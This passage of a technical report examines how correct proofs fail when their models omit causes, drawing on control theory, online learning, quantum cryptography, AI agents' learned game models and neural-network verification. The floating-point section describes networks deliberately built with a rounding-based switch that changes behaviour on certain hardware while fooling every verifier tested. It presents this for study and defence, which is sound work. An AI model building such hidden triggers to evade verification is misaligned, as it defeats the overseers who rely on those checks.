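Under KU introspection, an agent cannot know which event she is unaware of, but she may know that there is one. Schipper takes an example from the logicians Halpern and Rêgo, in which a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist because the specialist will have thought of diseases that the doctor has never heard of. In logic, the doctor's thought becomes "there is an x of which I am unaware". Halpern and Rêgo's first system could not represent a doctor who is unsure whether she has heard of everything, but their later one can, because it lets the available language differ from state to state.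 The doctor's suspicion gives her a reason to consult somebody, but she still doesn't know which disease to test for.

She cannot express the gap by giving the missing disease a probability of zero. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2012) shows the difference with three contracts for buying a firm. Under contract A the buyer bears the cost of a possible lawsuit, and under contract B the seller does. Contract C is like B, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit occurs. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between A and B but prefers both to C. A buyer who overlooked the clauses about the lawsuit is indifferent among all three. No probability explains this second buyer's indifference, because the lawsuit and its absence cannot both have probability zero.

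Statisticians sometimes add a single hypothesis, the *catch-all*, for everything nobody has thought of. *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints a 1962 discussion in which the statistician G.A. Barnard told his colleague Savage that probabilities add up to one only if they cover all possibilities. He thought it "just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses".

The difficulty with the catch-all appears in Bayes' rule. Let H₁, …, Hₙ be the listed hypotheses, C the catch-all "none of these", and D the data. Then

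P(C | D) = P(D | C) P(C) / [P(D | C) P(C) + Σ P(D | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ)].

The rule requires P(D | C), the *likelihood* of the catch-all, which is the probability of the data if the catch-all is true. A listed hypothesis such as "there is oil on the floor" predicts longer stopping distances, so an engineer can work out a likelihood for it. "Something else" predicts no stopping distance. Its likelihood is an average over the unlisted hypotheses G₁, G₂ and so on,

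P(D | C) = Σ P(D | Gₖ) P(Gₖ | C),

and nobody can calculate that without knowing what they are.

The words "something else" don't determine the catch-all's likelihood, and the choice of likelihood can decide the result. Suppose an engineer gives the catch-all a probability of 1%, and the cart then takes 12 m to stop. That distance has a chance of one in a thousand if one of the listed hypotheses is true. If the catch-all has a likelihood of 1, its probability rises to 91%. If its likelihood is also one in a thousand, its probability stays at 1%, and if its likelihood is zero, its probability drops to zero.

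The engineer can still compare the listed hypotheses, since the ratio of P(H₁ | D) to P(H₂ | D) does not involve C. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, build on this. They give the catch-all a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the method splits the catch-all into that hypothesis and a new catch-all, and keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. The engineer can use it to adjust her beliefs after somebody has thought of the crate.

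### What carries over to verification

These results concern knowledge, not program verification. The introspection conditions describe how an agent reflects on its own beliefs, and nothing in a reachability proof corresponds to that. The theorems do not show that any verification is unsound. They also do not show that every model leaves something out, since an agent who is aware of everything satisfies all the conditions of Dekel and colleagues.

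The relation between a poorer space and a richer one carries over. The cart proof establishes s and, as long as its premises hold, covers both (s, c) and (s, ¬c). But "the crate stays on" is an event of the richer space, and no calculation in the poorer one can settle it, because the poorer model lacks the vocabulary to express it.

An engineer might try to get around this problem by adding a step called "something else happens" to the model. As with the catch-all hypothesis, the name does not specify the step's effects, so she has to limit how much the step can change the distance and speed. She then needs evidence that causes she cannot name will stay within that limit.

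## Proofs that cover causes nobody has named

The theorems that come closest to escaping ontological closure allow for "something else" and leave its nature almost completely open. One from control engineering covers hidden state variables, and one from computer science holds for every sequence of outcomes. Cryptographers can prove that a key is secret without knowing what is inside the devices that produced it.

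### Hidden dynamics in a control loop

Suppose a cart has to drive to a mark on the floor and stay there. In the engineer's model, the cart moves at exactly the speed the controller commands, and the controller commands 1 m/s for every metre that remains. The model's only state variable is the cart's position. A real cart has more state variables, because its motor takes time to respond and its position signal arrives late.

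Engineers describe such a loop by its response to oscillations. If the mark oscillates at ω radians per second, the cart follows it with the transfer function T = 1/(s + 1), where s is iω and i is the square root of −1. The size of T is the ratio of the cart's swing to the mark's. It is close to 1 for slow movements and about 0.1 at 10 rad/s.

To allow for what the model leaves out, the engineer multiplies it by 1 + WΔ. Here Δ is unknown. It can be any stable linear system, with any number of state variables, that never amplifies an oscillation. In symbols, ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 1, where ‖·‖∞ is the highest amplification at any frequency. The engineer chooses W, whose size at each frequency is the largest relative error allowed there. The loop is stable for every such Δ if

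‖WT‖∞ < 1.

This follows from the small-gain theorem, which *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) traces to Zames in 1966. A signal that travels once around the loop, through Δ and WT, comes back multiplied by at most g = ‖WT‖∞. A disturbance of size d can therefore grow to at most d(1 + g + g² + …) = d/(1 − g), which is finite when g is below 1.

Take W = 0.5s + 0.2. The size of WT is √((0.25ω² + 0.04)/(ω² + 1)), which rises from 0.2 at zero frequency towards a peak of 0.5, so the loop is stable whatever Δ is. The allowed error is 20% for very slow movements, 100% at about 2 rad/s and 500% at 10 rad/s, where the model may have the direction of movement wrong.

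These errors include a delay of up to half a second in the position signal. A delay of τ seconds causes a relative error of at most ωτ, which is less than the size of W whenever τ is 0.5 or less. Modelling the delay exactly would take infinitely many state variables, because the state would have to include all of the signal still in transit. The proof covers the delay with one state variable, even if the engineer never thought of delays.

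With W = 1.2s + 0.2 the peak is 1.2, and the theorem proves nothing. According to *Network Effects on Robustness of Dynamic Systems* (2019), some permitted Δ then makes the loop unstable. *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems* (2024) adds that a constant is enough when the peak lies at zero or infinite frequency, as it does here. For a constant Δ, errors in the loop change as e^(st), where s solves

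s + 1 + Δ(1.2s + 0.2) = 0.

If Δ = −0.9, the solution is s = 10.25, so errors grow rapidly. With the smaller W, the same Δ gives s = −1.49, and errors die out.

This cart may still be stable if the test fails. For example, a delay of 1.2 s is within the larger bound, but the loop tolerates any delay below 1.57 s. *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) notes that the theorem is conservative for a system the engineer already knows and could check directly.

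The engineer still has to justify W by measurement. The guarantee does not hold for dynamics that exceed W or are unstable by themselves. Stability means only that finite disturbances have finite effects, so to show that the cart never hits a wall 0.67 m beyond the mark, the engineer would also need a limit on how hard anything can push it.

### Two missing poles

In the late 1970s, several groups proved stability for *adaptive* controllers, which adjust their own parameters while running. Such a controller is meant to make an unfamiliar *plant*, the engineers' word for whatever is under control, behave like a chosen reference model. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what these proofs assumed. All of them required an upper limit on the number of poles, which is in effect the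 number of state variables. The designer also had to know how many more poles than zeros the transfer function has. (Poles and zeros are the values of s at which it becomes infinite or zero.)

Their test plant was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The designer's model contains only the first factor. The second adds two poles whose effects die out 15 times faster. The plant is stable on its own. The controller starts with a feedback gain of 0.65. If the gain stayed there, the loop would remain stable despite the hidden poles, since the small-gain test gives a peak of about 0.14. In the designer's model, the loop would also be stable at any larger gain, but with the hidden poles it becomes unstable at a gain of about 17.

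The adaptation can push the gain that far. It multiplies the output error by another signal in the loop and adds up the product over time. If both signals contain an oscillation at the same frequency, say a sin ωt and c sin ωt, the sum contains the term (ac/2)t, which grows without bound. The adaptation mechanism therefore has infinite gain, and the small-gain theorem does not apply.

The published proofs used another theorem, which does not depend on the size of the gain. The version in the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) requires one part of the loop to be strictly positive real, which implies that its output is never more than 90° out of phase with its input. The designer's first-order model meets this condition, but with the hidden poles the lag reaches 180° at 16.1 rad/s, so corrections at that frequency arrive with the wrong sign.

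Rohrs and colleagues simulated the loop with several inputs. A command containing an oscillation at 16.1 rad/s made the output and the parameters grow steadily until the system went unstable, while a similar command at 8 rad/s did not cause instability. But adding a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t to the output, with the command held constant, caused a slower failure in which the output seemed to settle while a parameter drifted until the controller became unstable. Even a constant disturbance had this effect. A weaker disturbance takes longer to cause the failure, and the time is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size.

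The stability theorems were still correct, since this plant has more poles than they allow. Rohrs and colleagues argued that every physical plant has more poles than the theorems allow, because some high-frequency dynamics always remain unmodelled. They concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

When Rohrs and colleagues published a journal version in 1985, the editor noted that the paper had already caused years of discussion. Later work repaired the proofs for limited classes of hidden dynamics. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, used a projection algorithm, which keeps the adjustable parameters within preset limits. They proved that all signals then stay bounded for a class of hidden dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. A theorem in *Adaptive Control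 for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows an unmodelled term η as long as

|η| ≤ δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖),

where Y and U contain outputs and inputs, and δ does not exceed a threshold δ₀. If the model is a neural network, making it larger may reduce η but can also lower δ₀. In both cases the proof no longer excludes hidden dynamics altogether but puts a limit on them.

### Every sequence of outcomes

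Prediction with expert advice needs no such limit on how the world behaves. In each of T rounds, a forecaster assigns probabilities to N options, called experts, and then learns the loss of each, a number between 0 and 1. The forecaster's *regret* is its total expected loss minus the lowest total loss of any expert.

The Hedge algorithm, which *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) describes, multiplies the probability of an expert with loss ℓ by e^(−ηℓ) after each round and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The learning rate η determines how fast it abandons poor experts. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the standard theorem from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. With equal starting probabilities,

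regret ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8,

and with η = √(8 ln N / T) this becomes √((T/2) ln N). For 10,000 rounds and 10 experts the bound is about 107, or roughly 0.011 per round. It holds even if an adversary who knows the algorithm picks the losses.

The proof follows the experts' total weight. Give every expert a weight of 1 at the start, and multiply it by e^(−ηℓ) after each round. If the best expert has a total loss of L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*), so the total is at least that. In a round where the forecaster's expected loss is m, the total shrinks by a factor of at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), provided that the losses lie between 0 and 1. After T rounds, with L as the forecaster's total expected loss,

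e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + Tη²/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound. The only fact about the outcomes that the proof uses is the range of the losses.

The forecaster doesn't need to know T in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that a learning rate that falls over time gives a bound of √(T ln N), which is about 152 in the same example.

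The range matters much more. If losses can reach 100 but the forecaster keeps the learning rate meant for losses up to 1, the bound rises from 107 to about 537,000, more than half the largest possible total loss. In *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz removed the need to know the range beforehand. Their bounds depend on the sum of the squared payoffs, so one enormous loss still makes the bound enormous.

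A forecaster can have low regret and still be unsafe. Suppose the experts are ten ways of driving the cart, and a collision counts as a loss of 1. If all ten collide in every round, the forecaster has 10,000 collisions and no regret. If one of them never collides, the theorem still allows 107 expected collisions. Regret also compares the forecaster only with these ten options. If the only safe choice is to stop and call a technician, and that isn't one of the ten, regret can be zero while every round ends in a collision.

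The losses also have to count the harm. If they count only collisions with the wall, the bound still holds when crates fall on people.

Another problem arises when the forecaster's choices affect how the experts perform later. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (2017) constructs a case in which the experts are themselves learning algorithms. Every forecaster then has positive average regret on some sequence of losses, however many rounds there are, whereas Hedge's bound per round shrinks towards zero in the standard setting. A similar problem arises with a cart that can be wrecked, because the regret bound compares losses only in the rounds that took place, not in the future that a safer first choice would have led to. Researchers have proposed infra-Bayesian and mentor-based guarantees for AI agents partly to address irreversible mistakes.

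### Secrecy from a Bell test

In *quantum key distribution*, two people, Alice and Bob, create a shared secret key by measuring quantum particles. An eavesdropper, Eve, may have unlimited computing power. The usual security proofs include a model of the equipment, and attackers have exploited what that model omits. In a blinding attack, Eve shines bright light into a detector so that it registers a signal only when Bob chooses the same measurement as she does. The proof assumed that Bob's choice of measurement did not affect whether the detector registered a signal. *Security of device-independent quantum key distribution protocols* (Primaatmaja, Goh and colleagues, 2022) defines side-channels as "channels that are not modelled in the security proof", which makes them a case of ontological closure.

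*Device-independent* protocols treat the equipment as two black boxes. In a test round, Alice's box receives a random bit x and returns a bit a, and Bob's box receives y and returns b. They win the round if a and b differ when x = y = 1 and agree otherwise. Suppose the boxes had fixed their answers in advance, as a₀ and a₁ for Alice and b₀ and b₁ for Bob. To win with every pair of inputs, they would need

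a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. Boxes with predetermined answers can therefore win at most 75% of rounds on average, even if the list of answers changes each round. Boxes that use entangled particles can win about 85.4%.

A higher score than 75% is a *Bell violation*, and it means that no list of answers fixed the results beforehand. Eve cannot have a copy of a list that doesn't exist. If q is the share of rounds won, physicists usually report S = 8q − 4, which is 2 at the classical limit and 2.83 at the quantum maximum. For a given S, Eve's uncertainty about one of Alice's bits is at least

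1 − h(½ + ½√(S²/4 − 1)),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is zero bits at S = 2 and one full bit at the maximum.

The guarantee covers boxes with any number of hidden variables, including a memory of earlier rounds. Alice and Bob measure S themselves while the protocol runs and abort if it is too low, so they don't have to trust a figure from the manufacturer.

*Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem* (Nadlinger, Drmota and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature* in 2022) reported the first complete demonstration. The experiment used two trapped ions about 2 m apart and produced 95,628 new key bits in about eight hours. The users needed an initial shared key of 1.2 million bits, but the protocol consumed only 256 of them and left the rest usable. Two other experiments in 2022, one with single atoms and one with entangled photons, showed that generating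 a key over several hundred metres would be feasible with unlimited data.

In *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since extended the distance to 11 km with an analysis that allows for limited data. Their score of S = 2.612 means that Eve's uncertainty is at least 0.60 bits per round. After error correction, discarded rounds and statistical allowances, they estimate a secure key of 0.112 bits per entangled pair. At 100 km, they found a positive key rate only by assuming unlimited data. All their equipment was in one laboratory, with the fibre on spools.

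Meiers, Haen and colleagues (2026), in *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km*, also used spooled fibre. They simplified the far end by replacing the second atom with a direct measurement of the photon. They do not claim device-independent security, because they used the same data to choose the analysis time window and to calculate the result. They also report that a separate ion experiment in 2026 reached 10 km for limited data and 101 km for unlimited data.

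| Experiment | Link | Data | Bell score S | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadlinger and colleagues | Nodes 2 m apart | 1.5 million pairs in about 8 hours | 2.677, in a separate run | 95,628 bits |
| Lu and colleagues | 11 km of fibre | 1.208 million pairs in 624 hours | 2.612 | About 135,000 bits, estimated |
| Meiers and colleagues | 25 km of fibre | 10,908 successful trials | 2.75 | None claimed |

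Photon loss in the fibre remains a major obstacle to longer distances. In *Certification of quantum correlations at arbitrary distances through routed Bell tests*, Sekatski, Pauwels and colleagues (2026) propose a modified Bell test to get around it.

### What device-independent security still assumes

Nadlinger and colleagues list four remaining premises:

- Quantum theory is correct.
- Alice and Bob can stop information leaking from their laboratories.
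- They can choose the inputs to their boxes randomly and in private.
- They can trust their ordinary computers.

They also need to authenticate their messages so that Eve cannot impersonate either of them. According to *Towards a realization of device-independent quantum key distribution* (2018), completely dropping any of the usual premises gives Eve a way to learn the key.

The premise about quantum theory is close to claiming that physics has left nothing out. *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections* (2026) assumes that the theory is both correct and complete, since an incomplete theory might let Eve exploit behaviour that physicists don't know about. *Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) argues that completeness needs no separate assumption, because it follows as a theorem if quantum theory is correct and random choices are possible within relativistic spacetime.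 Correctness is still an assumption about nature. Primaatmaja and colleagues note that even if another theory replaced quantum mechanics, security might still be provable from the *no-signalling* principle, under which neither box's input can affect the other's output statistics.

Isolation is harder to secure. Early papers suggested that Eve could supply the boxes, but a malicious box could store the key and broadcast it later. Primaatmaja and colleagues therefore distinguish *uncharacterised* devices, which the proofs allow, from *untrusted* ones, which the proofs do not. *Advances in Quantum Cryptography* (2019) adds that lasting security depends on not reusing the devices in later protocols. Placing the boxes too far apart for a signal to pass between them during a measurement doesn't solve the problem, because a box could still send Eve the key afterwards.

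Nadlinger and colleagues moved each ion 3 µm out of the optical focus before measuring it, which weakened its coupling to the outside by a factor of more than 10,000. Lu and colleagues switched off a laser and filtered out stray light. Meiers and colleagues also rely on filters, but give no numerical bound on the ion's isolation. These measures all work against leaks that somebody has thought of, whereas the premise excludes every leak. In *Robustness of implemented device-independent protocols against constrained leakage*, Tan (2023) replaces perfect isolation with a limit on leakage and calculates how much a protocol can tolerate. Users then need evidence that leakage stays within that limit.

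### Where the vocabulary remains

In all three fields, the proof specifies the *interface*, the signals through which causes can act, without specifying the causes themselves. It also needs a bound on what happens at the interface and a premise that nothing relevant happens elsewhere.

| Guarantee | What it leaves open | Interface | Bound | What it assumes about everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
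| Loop stability | Stable hidden dynamics of any order | Speed command and position signal | Relative error no larger than W | No hidden influence bypasses these signals |
| Low regret | Every sequence of losses | The losses of N options | Losses between 0 and 1 | The losses include all the harm |
| Secret key | States and measurements inside the boxes | Inputs and outputs of two boxes | A high enough Bell score | Nothing else leaves the laboratories |

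The three bounds require different amounts of trust. An engineer estimates W from earlier measurements, and tomorrow's cart may exceed it. The range of the losses is set by definition, but every possible harm then has to be expressed on that scale. The Bell score is the best supported of the three because Alice and Bob measure it on the devices that produce the key, during the same run.

The last column of the table has no comparable test. If a box secretly sends each output to Eve by radio, Alice and Bob measure the same Bell score as with a box that doesn't. The cart's position signal is also the same whether or not the crate falls off. Somebody has to look for a radio signal or a falling crate to discover either problem, and neither is part of the interface.

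## Experiments that compare proofs about learned models with the real environment

Researchers who have the program of a small computer game can try every move in every position, then compare what the game allows with a valid proof about a model of it. Nobody can search a factory floor this way for everything a model leaves out.

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares proofs about a learned model with the real environment. Its AI agent plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players are not told the rules or goals. The agent writes its guesses about the rules as short Python programs, and it may not make another move while any guess contradicts what it has recorded. It then simplifies the rules and translates them into Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

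### Two levels that nobody can win

The main experiment uses a game in which a block moves around a grid and casts spells that change its size, teleport it or fire a shot. Moves and spells use up a budget, and picking up fuel returns ten units. Pan and colleagues built two new levels, 4 and 5. They exhaustively searched 905,587 configurations on level 4 and 1,423,609 on level 5, which showed that the lowest winning budgets are 19 and 36. They then set the budgets one unit too low, at 18 and 35, without telling the agents.

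The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, played each level in three runs of up to eight attempts. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 without the new method and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the same levels with ordinary coding tools.

One way to prove that a level is unwinnable is to give every position w a number V(w) that never exceeds the cost of winning from there. Lean checks that

V(w) ≤ cost of the move + V(w′)

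for every legal move from w to w′, and that V is zero or less at every winning position. Adding up these inequalities along a winning route shows that the route costs at least V(w₀), where w₀ is the starting position. If V(w₀) is 19 and the budget is 18, no sequence of moves wins, including the sequences that the agent never tried.

All six runs of the agent produced proofs that the Lean kernel accepted, but only four of the agent's six bounds were right. None of the twelve comparison runs produced an accepted proof.

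| Level | True minimum | Bound first proved | Bound after feedback | Does the final proof hold for the game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 20 | 19 | Yes |
| 4 | 19 | 19 | None given | Yes |
| 4 | 19 | 19 | None given | No |
| 5 | 36 | 37 (counted as correct) | None given | Yes |
| 5 | 36 | 36 | None given | Yes |
| 5 | 36 | 47 | 37 (counted as correct) | Yes |

Pan and colleagues accepted 37 on level 5 because those runs counted one unit for the winning move, which uses none in the game. No agent could have observed this on a level it never won.

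The bound of 20 came from a mistake about fuel. When the large block walks, the game checks for fuel only under its top-left quarter, but when a small block grows, the game checks under the whole block. The most efficient route shrinks the block and regrows it over the fuel, and the agent's rules did not include this way of picking up fuel. The bound of 47 came from a misread shot. Terrain had blocked the shot, but the agent concluded that shots have a limited range.

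Neither proof contained a logical error, and both levels were unwinnable at their sealed budgets. But if the budget on level 4 had been 19, the first of these models would have supported an equally valid proof that the level was unwinnable, even though it could be won. The agent's instructions had included a warning that a model stricter than the game is "the dangerous direction".

Fuel, terrain, shots and the size of the block were all visible on the screen. The agent was wrong about what could happen to them, so its mistakes are more like leaving out the cart's brake release than leaving out the crate. The experiment shows that a valid proof can rest on a model that lacks a relevant transition, but it doesn't test whether an agent would notice a quantity that never appears on the screen.

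### When a proof about the model holds for the game

The usual way to apply a proof about a model to the real system is to show that the model permits everything the system can do. Pan and colleagues use a weaker condition, that the model be a *sufficient cover* of the task. This means it can reproduce, step by step, every optimal winning sequence in the real environment. For tasks with a budget, the optimal sequences are those that use the least of it.

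A short proof by contradiction shows that this is enough. Suppose the model has no winning sequence but the game has one. Then the game also has an optimal winning sequence, which the model can reproduce because it is a sufficient cover. This contradicts the assumption that the model has no winning sequence. A model may therefore omit any number of moves, as long as it keeps those in the optimal winning sequences.

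Sufficient cover is hard to use as evidence, though. Once a proof shows that the model has no win, the condition holds exactly when the game has no win either. If the game can be won, the model has failed to reproduce the easiest win. If it can't, there is nothing to reproduce, and even a very poor model meets the condition. The same is true of a safety proof, with accidents in place of wins. Evidence that the model covers the relevant accidents has to come from outside the proof.

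Pan and colleagues got that evidence from the game's own program. For each proof, they took the condition meant to hold throughout play and checked whether it was true at the start, whether every real move within the budget preserved it, and whether it excluded every winning position. This is the same induction used for the cart's invariant, but with the game's transitions instead of the model's. Five of the six proofs passed, including the two that had wrong bounds until the agent repaired them.

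The models used in the three proofs for level 5 left out some real moves, such as a blocked move that turns the block on the spot. The researchers extended the proofs to cover these moves and checked every inequality again. Programs outside Lean generated the list of real moves, so the result also depends on those programs.

The failed proof had the correct bound of 19, but its model missed a refund and let the block collect fuel where the game does not. A correct bound therefore did not guarantee that the proof applied to the game.

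### Finding the wrong rule

Checking the proof more carefully would not have exposed these mistakes. Pan and colleagues tested their verification procedure by inserting 18 wrong rules into three models, and it caught none of them. It did reject all 12 invalid proof certificates they tried. Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the rules it receives, but it has no access to the game.

The researchers then told the two runs with wrong bounds that the game allowed a win below their bounds, without revealing the lower figure, the route or the faulty rule. Within four more attempts, both runs found the mistake, corrected the rule and proved the right bound. GPT-6 Astra had twice put the minimum for level 4 at 22. After the same hint, it corrected both figures to 19 but proved neither. Claude Opus 5.5, working without the method, corrected neither of its two wrong bounds.

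This is good evidence that explicit rules make a model easier to repair, but the hint came from researchers who had already searched the whole game. An engineer whose proof about the cart omits the crate gets no such hint before the accident.

In another test, Pan and colleagues put one wrong rule at a time into an accurate model, then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the faulty model and a valid proof based on it. Claude had to find a move in the game that contradicted the wrong rule. On level 4, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs, not much better than random play, which succeeded in 12. It succeeded in 29 runs when given a list of the rules the proof depended on, and still only 30 when told which rule was wrong.

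Such a list is the kind of aid Rushby praised in PVS, and here it helped almost as much as naming the faulty rule. On the harder level 5, the corresponding figures were 1, 3 and 5 of 21 runs. Each fault was in a rule the model already contained, so the test did not cover events that had no rule, such as the cart's brake release.

These levels are small enough to search completely, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. The agent also sees the effects of each move at once. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method with richer hidden state, delayed feedback or chance. Six runs are too few to estimate how often learned models are wrong, even in games like this one.

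### Rules that sampled play rarely triggers

The agent's wrong rules had matched every move it had recorded. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, calculated how likely wrong rules are to pass such a check. In his experiments, a language model writes the rules of a game as a program, and a planner uses the program to choose moves. The program is accepted if it correctly predicts every move in a sample of randomly played games.

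Suppose a rule comes into play in a fraction r of random games. The chance that N independent games all miss it is

(1 − r)^N.

Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak to a small chess-like game. If both generals survive to the 100-move limit, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A sample of 40 random games has a 36% chance of containing no game decided by the tiebreak. In that case, a program with the rule and one without it make identical predictions about everything in the sample, so the sample can't be used to tell which program is correct.

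He then ran 20 trials in which the instructions he gave to the language model GPT-5.4-mini left out the tiebreak. Nine of the resulting programs passed the check, and in all nine cases the tiebreak had not come up in the sample. Players that planned with these programs scored 34.5% against an opponent with the true rules, where an even match would give about 50%.

More data did not solve the problem for the models Aguilar Martín tested, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken. In 120 trials with up to 200 games in the first batch and fresh games after each correction, every program lacked the rule. He then discovered that his software had cut off the error messages before the part that showed the correct result. With complete messages, all 12 further programs still lacked the rule, though nine of them were correct in nearly everything else.

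Sampled checks work in some cases. For noughts and crosses, Aguilar Martín compared an accepted program with the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. He also found almost no hidden errors in other small games when the language model had the complete rules. Sampled checks can miss errors when random play rarely reaches the situations that a competent player seeks out.

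A follow-up, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), moves the experiment to physical motion and includes a cart much like the one in this report. The model tracks the cart's position and speed but omits a wall in its environment. Random driving rarely reaches the wall, so the model can pass the check. A planner that relies on the model drives the cart toward a large reward on the far side of the wall, and the cart ended up pinned against the wall in every episode.

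Newer data sometimes repaired this model. When the sample included collisions, GPT-5 family language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 trials across the cart's wall and a similar stop on a pendulum. In 156 other trials, they never recovered the rule for a two-dimensional region that stops whatever enters it, even though simple curve fitting could often locate the region from the same data. Here too, the experimenter had built the obstacle and knew what to look for.

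### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A proof about a trained neural network can fail when the network runs, even though the network's formulas and weights are known exactly. This happens because most proofs use real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits and need rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish *theoretical soundness*, where the computed bounds contain the exact real-number output, from *practical soundness*, where they contain the output of the deployed network.

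Slides from the company Continental (2026) illustrate the difference with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1. In the standard 64-bit format, whole numbers just above 2⁵³ are two apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, and adding the second 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s together first gives the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2. A verifier that adds in this order computes an interval that contains only 2⁵³ + 2. The interval is correct for real numbers, but a processor that adds the 1s to 2⁵³ one at a time gets 2⁵³, which is outside it.

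An attacker can build such a sum into a network as a switch that changes the network's behaviour on certain hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks like this that misled every verifier they tested. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already reported that rounding caused failures in two verifiers.

How much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with is less clear. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers. A certificate guarantees that no image within a distance ε of the original gets a different label. The program issues one if

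m > Lε,

where m is the score of the winning label minus that of a rival, and L limits how fast this lead can change. The condition must hold for every rival label.

Murray searched for images that would refute certificates for three ordinarily trained networks at the usual distances and found none. He then took a network that reads handwritten digits, added a million to each value in its last hidden layer, and subtracted the effect at the output. The two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those. He also refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%, for a similarly altered network that classifies colour photographs.

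One remedy is to verify the deployed code directly, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose verification tools on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of them and an incorrect one for 3%.

Murray instead puts a limit on the effect of rounding. His condition is

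m − Lε − E > 0,

where m is now the lead that the deployed network computes, and E bounds the rounding error at the original image plus the largest possible error at any image within ε. The bound holds for any order of adding up the products in a layer, so nobody has to know which order the processor uses. It does assume a particular way of rounding, and it excludes networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose own evaluation introduces rounding errors. Some systems also replace extremely small results with zero, and for those Murray has to use different constants.

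## Case reports of correct proofs whose models left something out

Engineers who verify real software don't know in advance what their model leaves out, unlike experimenters who build the obstacle themselves. Four cases from software and network security show how people discovered what was missing.

### A JavaScript engine and the instruction cache

Browsers run the JavaScript in web pages with a program called an engine. For speed, the engine's just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates frequently run parts of the JavaScript into machine code while the page is running. The compiler assumes, for example, that a variable that has always held a whole number will continue to do so, and it adds a check in case the assumption is wrong. If it wrongly leaves out a check, a malicious page may be able to corrupt the browser's memory. Microsoft found that about 45% of the vulnerabilities catalogued in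 V8, Chrome's engine, since 2019 involved JIT compilation.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small engine of this kind and a Lean proof that it never crashes. AI agents under Ebner's direction wrote both in four weeks, producing about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean. The proof is about the compiled program, which runs instruction by instruction in a model of the processor and of a Linux process. The model has a next step for every permitted action but none after a crash, so a process that tries to read memory it doesn't have, for instance, gets stuck. The theorem is that, for every command line and every set of files, the process has either exited or can take another step in any state it can reach. Since the JavaScript program is one of the files, the theorem covers every JavaScript program and all the machine code the compiler could generate from it.

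The agents completed the first version of the proof, for RISC-V processors, on 6 November 2026. Its model lacked an instruction cache, where a processor core keeps copies of instructions, so new code took effect as soon as a JIT compiler wrote it into memory. A real RISC-V core may keep using the old copies until the program has Linux flush the cache.

The model also placed all memory below address 2³⁸. That is the limit in one RISC-V addressing mode, but others allow addresses up to 2⁴⁷ or 2⁵⁶. The engine stores an address in 48 bits of a 64-bit value and uses the other 16 to mark the value's type, so it would turn the address 2⁴⁸ + 4096 into 4096 and access the wrong memory. The address limit was a bound set too tight, like the one on the cart's braking on an oily floor, rather than a missing variable like the cache or the speed of the moving gate.

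Neither the proof nor testing had found either problem, although the engine had run about 200 malformed and hostile programs and its output had matched that of an established engine. Ebner then asked an agent based on a different AI model to judge how strong the safety claim was and which assumptions were unrealistic, and it pointed out both problems within minutes.

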